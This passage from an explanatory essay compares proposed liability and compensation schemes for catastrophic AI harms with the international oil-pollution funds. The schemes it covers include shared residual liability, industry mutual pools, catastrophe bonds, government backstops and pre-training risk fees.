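Insurers would also supervise the companies they cover. American nuclear insurers inspect the plants they insure, and members of one industry mutual must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the national regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. P&I clubs have similar power over shipowners.

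### Making the rest of the industry pay

In most American states, if an insurance company fails, a guaranty association collects money from the surviving insurers to pay the claims of the failed company's customers. Friedman (2025) proposes applying the same principle to AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each was.

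Suppose the damage came to $100 billion and the responsible developer could pay $40 billion. Three other developers, with risk scores of 5, 3 and 2, would owe $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion. If the first had halved its score to 2.5, it would have owed $20 billion and the others $24 billion and $16 billion. Each developer would therefore have a reason to reduce its own risk, and to press the others to reduce theirs, because it might have to pay for their accidents.

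The flat oil levy does not adjust for risk. Friedman suggests estimating an AI developer's risk from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measure how big a company is more than how careful it is, so a formula built only on them would work much like a levy on tonnage.

Like the 1992 Fund, Friedman's plan collects money from other companies when the liable company cannot pay, but it collects from a different group. Applied to the Prestige oil spill, the plan would have made other tanker owners pay instead of oil receivers. Friedman also sets no ceiling on what the rest of the industry could owe.

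The plan does not specify when the other developers would start to pay. If they paid only after the responsible developer had used up everything it had, that developer would have the most reason to be careful. But Friedman worries that its collapse might interrupt valuable safety work or let a less scrupulous rival buy its technology, and so considers triggers short of bankruptcy, such as a fixed sum. The other developers' money could then be a loan to the responsible one. The plan depends on courts finding someone liable, and Friedman takes no position on whether that liability should be strict.

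Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, would use an industry fund for the cases in which courts find nobody liable, for instance because no one could have foreseen what the system did. Their models are the schemes that protect bank depositors, insurance customers and investors. They oppose strict liability for all AI and would even make negligence harder to prove. A common legal test treats a company as careless if the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L) is greater than the cost of a precaution (B). They would add the social benefit of AI (U), so that a company would be careless only if

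P × L > B + U

For example, suppose a company refuses to spend €80,000 on a precaution against a 1% chance of a €10 million loss. The company would be negligent under the ordinary test, because the expected loss is €100,000. It would not be negligent if a court also counted a social benefit of €30,000.

Membership of the fund would probably be compulsory, because otherwise careful companies might stay out and leave only the riskiest to pay. Erdélyi and Erdélyi compare collecting contributions in advance with collecting them after an accident, which is what the 1992 Fund mostly does. Money collected in advance is more certain to be available when victims need it.

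They also describe a plan that resembles the oil scheme more than their own does. In 2018 the American law professor Tracy Pearl proposed a fund for people injured or killed in self-driving car crashes, paid for by a tax on each sale. Buyers and sellers would both contribute because both benefit from the technology. Victims could still sue unless they accepted money from the fund. Like the Fund Convention, this plan spreads the cost beyond the companies that make or run the machine that causes the harm.

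### Mutual pools modelled on P&I clubs

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) takes the shipowners' clubs themselves as the model. Shipowners founded the first one in 1855, when marine insurers would not cover their new liabilities for injured crew and passengers. Afroze sees AI companies in the same position because insurers such as W.R. Berkley have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

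Each pool would serve one sector, starting with finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies that sell or use AI systems would have to join if they were large enough, for example if they used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members with better safety practices would pay less. A pool would cover claims of up to $50 million itself, share the part between $50 million and $500 million with the other pools, and buy reinsurance for anything higher.

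A P&I club normally pays because a shipowner is liable. Afroze's pools would pay victims without proof of fault, then recover the money from members that were negligent or broke the rules. This makes them more like the 1992 Fund, which can also pay first and sue later, although Afroze's argument does not draw on the oil funds. Most of the examples are everyday failures such as biased hiring software, and the largest is a medical system that harms many patients.

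### The 2026 coverage tower

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), combines several of these ideas. Its contributors come from insurers, universities and AI companies, though they do not all endorse everything in it. Trout and colleagues expect that businesses using AI agents could buy insurance with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers work together on data, standards and testing. They also sketch a "coverage tower" for the worst accidents, in which each layer pays after the one below it runs out.

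The private layers could include a mutual owned by the frontier developers, which would also inspect its members and fund safety research. Investors could add money through catastrophe bonds, which earn them a high return but lose them some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive because the full sum must be held in trust from the start, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. The government would cover losses above the private layers. Trout and colleagues also suggest adopting Friedman's proposal to share liability for whatever the responsible developer cannot pay, and making liability strict and exclusive for some catastrophic harms.

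The main precedent for the government's role is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government provides backing beyond that. The industry's layer is about thirteen times the most that all three oil layers together can pay for one spill. In return for its backing, a government could require AI companies to improve security, be more open or pay a premium. The proportions in the tower are illustrative, and Trout and colleagues leave a full design to a later paper.

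### Strict liability without a fund

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the non-profit offered to American state legislatures in 2026, relies on liability alone. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if an AI model caused at least 100 deaths, seriously injured at least 500 people, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion in property damage. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

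The bill has no cap on damages, no fund and no duty to buy insurance. Its $5 million limit applies only to civil penalties sought by a state's attorney general, and does not apply when critical infrastructure is harmed. Companies that only use or resell the model would not be liable under the bill, but victims could still sue them under other laws, so the bill channels claims less fully than the oil treaties do.

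The bill's findings point out that no victim or downstream company could absorb a catastrophe of this size. The developer may not be able to either. Holding several developers liable gives victims more than one company to pursue, but only if more than one helped to build the model. Victims would bear any loss beyond the liable companies' combined assets and any insurance those companies had chosen to buy, as oil spill victims could before the Fund Convention.

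### The proposals compared

| Scheme | Who is liable or pays first | Cap on that layer | Who pays next | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil treaties | Shipowner and its insurer | Yes, by ship size | Oil receivers, up to a second and third ceiling | None; created after the Torrey Canyon |
| EU injury fund | The fund, paid for by providers or distributors | Not specified | Nobody; the fund might recover its costs from liable parties | Oil funds and five other schemes |
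| Trout | Frontier developer and its insurer | Yes, well above its own assets | Government, for uninsurable risks | Nuclear power |
| Friedman | Developer that caused the harm | Its ability to pay, or a lower trigger | Other frontier developers | Insurance guaranty associations |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Whoever is liable under existing law | Not specified | A fund at least partly paid for by the AI industry | Financial guarantee schemes |
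| Afroze | The sector's pool | $50 million | Other pools up to $500 million, then reinsurers | P&I clubs |
| Trout and colleagues | Frontier developer and private cover | Not specified | Rest of the industry, then government | Nuclear power |
| Future of Life Institute | Frontier developers that contributed to the model | No | Nobody | Common law on abnormally dangerous activities |

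## Whether the oil model would work for a very large AI harm

The case for copying the oil funds is an argument from analogy. A tanker spill and an AI disaster can both do more damage than the responsible company can pay for, so a scheme that works for one might work for the other. The argument rests on five premises about AI:

1. The law can name one party as liable.
2. A court or fund can define the damage and trace it to its source.
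3. A second group benefits from the activity, and a levy can charge that group by a unit that is easy to count.
4. The ceiling on compensation is close to the size of the loss.
5. Sharing the cost does not make those who control the risk less careful.

Tanker spills mostly meet these conditions, although the Prestige claims far exceeded the compensation ceiling and economists doubt that shipowners take enough care when their liability is capped. AI harms meet them less well, especially the condition on the size of the loss.

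### Naming one party to pay

A frontier developer that runs its model on its own servers is a plausible counterpart to the shipowner because it can test the model, watch how customers use it and withdraw it. A counterpart is harder to identify for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (weights) for anyone to download, alter and run.

Suppose one company publishes a model, a second retrains it and removes its safeguards, and a third sells access to the result, which causes a disaster. The law professor Gabriel Weil discussed a similar chain in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Under the rules Weil favours, victims might be able to sue all three. A company whose own step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only if they were careless. In most American states, a victim could collect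 the full amount from any one of the liable companies.

That is the opposite of channelling, and it helps victims only if at least one of the companies is rich and within a court's reach. Tran gives the example of a South-East Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company. The local firm is easier to hold liable, and the law on the American company's responsibility is unsettled.

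Lawmakers could make the original developer liable, as the oil treaties did with the shipowner. A draft regulation that the European Parliament proposed in 2020 would have required the operator of a lower-risk AI system to compensate the victim if a third party had modified the system and was untraceable or could not pay. A similar rule for open-weight developers would make them guarantors for everyone who alters their models. They cannot recall the copies, so their main precaution would be to test a model thoroughly and not publish a dangerous one. That incentive makes sense for models that could help cause mass harm, but it works only on developers with assets that a court can seize.

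The same draft would have conflicted with the oil treaties if an AI system had steered a tanker onto rocks. The *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* makes the registered owner pay for the spill no matter who or what was steering. It also bars claims against the pilot and anyone else who "performs services for the ship". A company that runs the navigation system from shore might qualify for this protection, but one that only sold the software might not, since the treaty does not protect the shipbuilder either.

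The EU draft instead made the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, including whoever controlled and benefited from a system's use and whoever continuously supplied its data and essential support. On an autonomous tanker, these could be the ship's manager and the navigation company. The treaty bars claims against the manager and perhaps against the navigation company. Simon Baughen, a professor of shipping law, pointed out in IISTL's *EU Parliament suggests civil liability regulation for artificial intelligence* that the draft made no exception for the maritime treaties and would have overridden conflicting national rules. The draft also capped compensation for property damage and economic loss at €1 million, a limit suited to individual accidents rather than a polluted coast.

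The EU never adopted the draft. For this kind of accident, the treaty is better for victims, who do not have to find out whether the software, a sensor or the crew failed. The treaty works because a ship has a registered owner and an insurance certificate. A copied AI model has neither, so lawmakers would have to create a register or accept that some copies have no identifiable owner.

### Defining and tracing the damage

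Investigators can see oil on a beach and compare a sample with a suspected ship's cargo, but a cyberattack leaves less certain evidence. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly insurers' public statements. They point out that the same loss may count as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime. The AI may have caused the loss, served as a tool or been only incidental to it.

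If attackers used an AI agent to shut down a power grid, a court would also have to decide whether they could have done it without the agent. Investigators might need access to the model, and Trout and colleagues note that this raises concerns about trade secrets and security.

The attacker might also be a government. Trout and colleagues cite reports that in 2025 Anthropic caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude model for 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. If a similar campaign destroyed equipment instead of stealing data, a fund with the oil treaties' exceptions might refuse to pay by treating the attack as an act of war. Private insurance would be little help, since existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025).

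Lawmakers could leave out these exceptions. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that nuclear operators that failed to take adequate security measures remain liable for harm by third parties. A similar rule could make an AI developer liable for an attack that reasonable safeguards would have stopped.

An engineered disease would be harder still, because the attackers might have used a model for one step among many, alongside textbooks and laboratory training. A developer's records could show how its model helped, but the developer would have no records if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

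A fund would also have to decide which economic losses count. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the 11 September attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $14 billion for loss of life and $42 billion for property. The other $94 billion, or 63%, was mostly lost economic output, which they attribute largely to fear. The oil funds pay hoteliers near a polluted beach for empty rooms. After an AI-assisted outbreak, a fund could face similar claims from an airline on the other side of the world that had lost passengers.

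A fund could avoid some of these disputes by paying when a specified event occurs, such as an attack that cuts power to a million homes, if an official inquiry finds that AI played a substantial part. This would be faster than proving every causal link, but it would exclude people harmed by events just outside the definition, as the oil treaties exclude spills of jet fuel. The approach could work for many cyberattacks, but not for a disease whose origin nobody could establish.

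### Charging those who benefit

The closest counterparts to oil receivers are the businesses and public bodies that buy AI services. They benefit from the technology, can choose their suppliers and are located where governments can bill them. Friedman would charge other frontier developers, but they are more like other shipowners. Chip makers and cloud companies also profit from AI, but a levy on them would depend on the few countries where they are based.

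A levy also has to be charged per unit of something. A tonne of crude oil is a good unit because it is easy to measure and because larger quantities can cause larger spills. AI has no unit that is both as easy to measure and as closely related to the size of the possible harm.

| Possible unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Large data centres are hard to hide | Better methods can produce dangerous abilities with less computing power |
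| Revenue or spending | Companies already keep accounts | Misses models that people download and run for free |
| Usage | Reflects how much each customer relies on AI | Counts a harmless request the same as a dangerous one |

Spending is probably the most practical basis for the levy. Like the oil levy, an AI levy would not need to measure danger exactly if other rules dealt with safety. Collection could also be simple. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. Those companies could report sales by country, and governments could bill the largest customers.

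Charging users in member states would raise money even if the developer were abroad and refused to cooperate, as the oil levy does when the ship is foreign. But the developer would lose money only if the fund could sue it or the charge led customers to buy less. The oil treaties reach foreign shipowners by requiring insurance certificates from ships that use a member state's ports. A government could require similar proof of cover before a developer sold AI services in its market. It would have much less power over a model anyone can download or an attack from a country outside the scheme.

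Tran expects arguments over whether countries with little AI should share the cost of other countries' risks, as happened with nuclear power. A levy on AI spending would make cost-sharing easier for those countries to accept, because countries that bought little AI would pay little.

### Matching the ceiling to the loss

At the exchange rate that IOPC Funds (2025) used for March 2025, the 750 million SDR available from all three oil layers was worth about $997 million. To suggest how large an AI catastrophe could be, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The oil money would cover 0.8% of the Katrina damage and 0.006% of the pandemic's cost. If the fund had to pay every claimant the same share of their loss, a person who lost $10,000 would receive about $80 after a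 disaster on Katrina's scale and 62 cents after one on the scale of Covid-19.

A higher ceiling is possible, but somebody has to supply the money.

| Source of money or proposed cap | Amount | Share of $125 billion | Share of $16 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three oil layers | $1 billion | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| First AI catastrophe bonds, estimated | $0.35–0.5 billion | 0.3–0.4% | 0.002–0.003% |
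| Later AI catastrophe bonds, estimated | $3–5 billion | 2.4–4% | 0.02–0.03% |
| Private and industry layers for American nuclear power | $13.5 billion | 11% | 0.08% |
| Most insurance cover one company can buy, estimated | $20 billion | 16% | 0.1% |
| Cap of the size Trout discusses | $200 billion | All | 1.3% |

A levy on users could raise more than most of these. Suppose AI customers in the member states spent $500 billion a year. A $1 billion disaster would cost them 0.2% of one year's spending, and a $125 billion disaster would cost them 25%. If the fund could borrow the money to pay victims first, customers could spread that 25% over ten years at 2.5% a year, before interest. A $16 trillion disaster would take all of their AI spending for 32 years.

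*Catastrophic Liability* observes that capping nuclear liability does not limit the harm an accident can do. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a high cap backed by compulsory insurance would leave victims better off. Without a cap, insurers would face an open-ended risk and premiums would be prohibitive. Trout also thinks lower premiums are worth having because AI may bring benefits that its developers cannot charge for.

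Trout's reasoning supports a high cap, not one as low as a shipowner's. Trout also later estimated that a single company could buy at most $20 billion of insurance, a tenth of the $200 billion figure.

The largest AI companies might be able to pay more themselves. Trout judged in a 2025 paper that a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt many AI start-ups, but was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, whose market values were already in the low trillions of dollars. A Katrina-sized bill would be about 6% of the market value of a developer worth $2 trillion.

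But market value reflects the profits investors expect, not cash the company holds, and a disaster caused by the company's own model could destroy those expectations. If the shares lost 90% of their value, the company would be worth $200 billion, and raising $125 billion by selling new shares would be extremely difficult. Its competitors' shares would probably fall too, just when Friedman's plan required them to help pay. Oil receivers do not have this problem, because people still buy oil after a spill. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI would also be less exposed than AI developers, which is a good reason to include users in the levy.

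#### Catastrophe bonds and a government guarantee

Catastrophe bonds reduce the problem of collapsing share prices because investors put up the money in advance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue them. It assumes that five developers would each pay investors about $10 million a year. If the expected loss were 2% of the money at risk, and investors wanted an extra four to six times that amount to accept such an uncertain risk, the annual cost would be

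2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

At that price, $50 million a year would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to the proposal, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if participation widened or cover became compulsory.

The bond contract would have to specify what triggers payment. A court award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of resources, would be faster but might be a poor sign of harm. Basing payment on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was at fault, but a careless developer would then bear less of the cost of its own mistakes. Investors might also demand higher returns because their technology shares would fall at the same time as their bonds. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do,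 so Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices alone would reveal the true risk.

A government could cover losses that exceed the private money available. Trout and colleagues argue that it is already exposed to those losses, since it cannot credibly promise to let essential industries fail or leave disaster victims without help. Charging for a guarantee in advance would at least make the industry pay something for it. They contrast the federal guarantee for nuclear power, which has earned the government a modest net income, with the one for terrorism insurance, which is a subsidy and seems to have encouraged some carelessness. The oil treaties provide no precedent for such a guarantee because they do not require states to pay compensation above the Supplementary Fund's ceiling. An American guarantee would need explicit terms for victims in other countries.

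### Keeping developers careful

If others will pay for part of an accident, a developer has less reason to prevent one. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company pay until it has nothing left before anyone else contributes. Pooling would then cover only what the company could not have paid anyway, a loss that now falls on the public. Basing the other developers' shares on risk is also meant to discourage carelessness.

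Fear of a competitor's accident could also make developers inspect one another, agree on safety rules or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. Friedman would exempt this cooperation from competition law. If developers suspected that pooling had made a competitor reckless, they would have more reason to intervene.

A flat levy on many users would not have this effect. A refinery that received 10 million of the 1.45 billion tonnes counted in 2024 would pay 0.7% of the 1992 Fund's levy for a major spill, so it would gain little by paying for better ship inspections. By contrast, a developer with a fifth of the total risk score under Friedman's plan would owe 20% of the shortfall. The fees for the US government's nuclear guarantee had a similar problem to the flat levy. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes how the government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum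 power by a fixed rate. An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

An AI levy could vary with the safety record of each customer's supplier. If customers of a well-rated developer paid 0.5% of their spending and customers of a poorly rated one paid 2%, a company that spent $10 million a year would save $150,000 by choosing the better-rated one. This would give customers a reason to care about safety, which the oil levy does not give oil receivers. It would require ratings that developers could not easily manipulate.

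Trout (2025) concludes that the race for market share, overconfidence and underinvestment in safety research distort AI developers' decisions more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents. If that is right, a compensation fund would have little effect on AI safety, which would depend on inspection and regulation, as tanker safety probably did. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes who pays from who is responsible, and warns that insurance alone risks moral hazard.

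### Harms that leave nobody to pay

Some harms are beyond any compensation scheme. A disaster might kill the victims and their families, bankrupt every contributor or stop the courts from working. Human extinction would leave nobody to claim compensation. The threat of having to pay afterwards cannot deter a company in these cases, so Weil and Trout look for ways to charge companies before a disaster happens.

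Weil would use punitive damages, which a court can award on top of the victim's actual loss. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would also pay for the risk it had taken. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that would kill a million people in one case out of 10,000, and everyone in one case out of a million. With a world population of eight billion, the expected number of deaths is

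(1,000,000 ÷ 10,000) + (8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 100 + 8,000 = 8,100

If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $81 billion. Weil would spread such a sum over the cases that victims can bring to court, charging more in those where preventing the smaller accident would also have helped prevent the catastrophe.

Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be new and might violate the US Constitution, that suitable warning accidents might be rare, that courts would estimate the risks inconsistently, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety. Weil accepts that juries would be inaccurate, but thinks the threat would still work if their errors did not consistently favour one side. Even if Weil is right, there is still the problem of a developer that could not pay an $81 billion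 award.

Trout proposes that the government charge a fee before each large training run, in return for covering disasters that private insurers cannot. If the chance of a $10 trillion disaster were one in 100,000, the fee for that risk would be $100 million. The probabilities would come from regular surveys of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. If respondents expected 10% of experts to call a risk high and 25% did so, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

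The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. The standard matching formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. Under it, a project with four contributions of $1 million would receive $16 million in total, including $12 million of public money, while a project with a single contribution of $4 million would receive no public money.

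Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for human extinction either, so for that risk the fee is in effect a tax on danger. The fee would also not apply to a developer that trained its models in a country without such a scheme.
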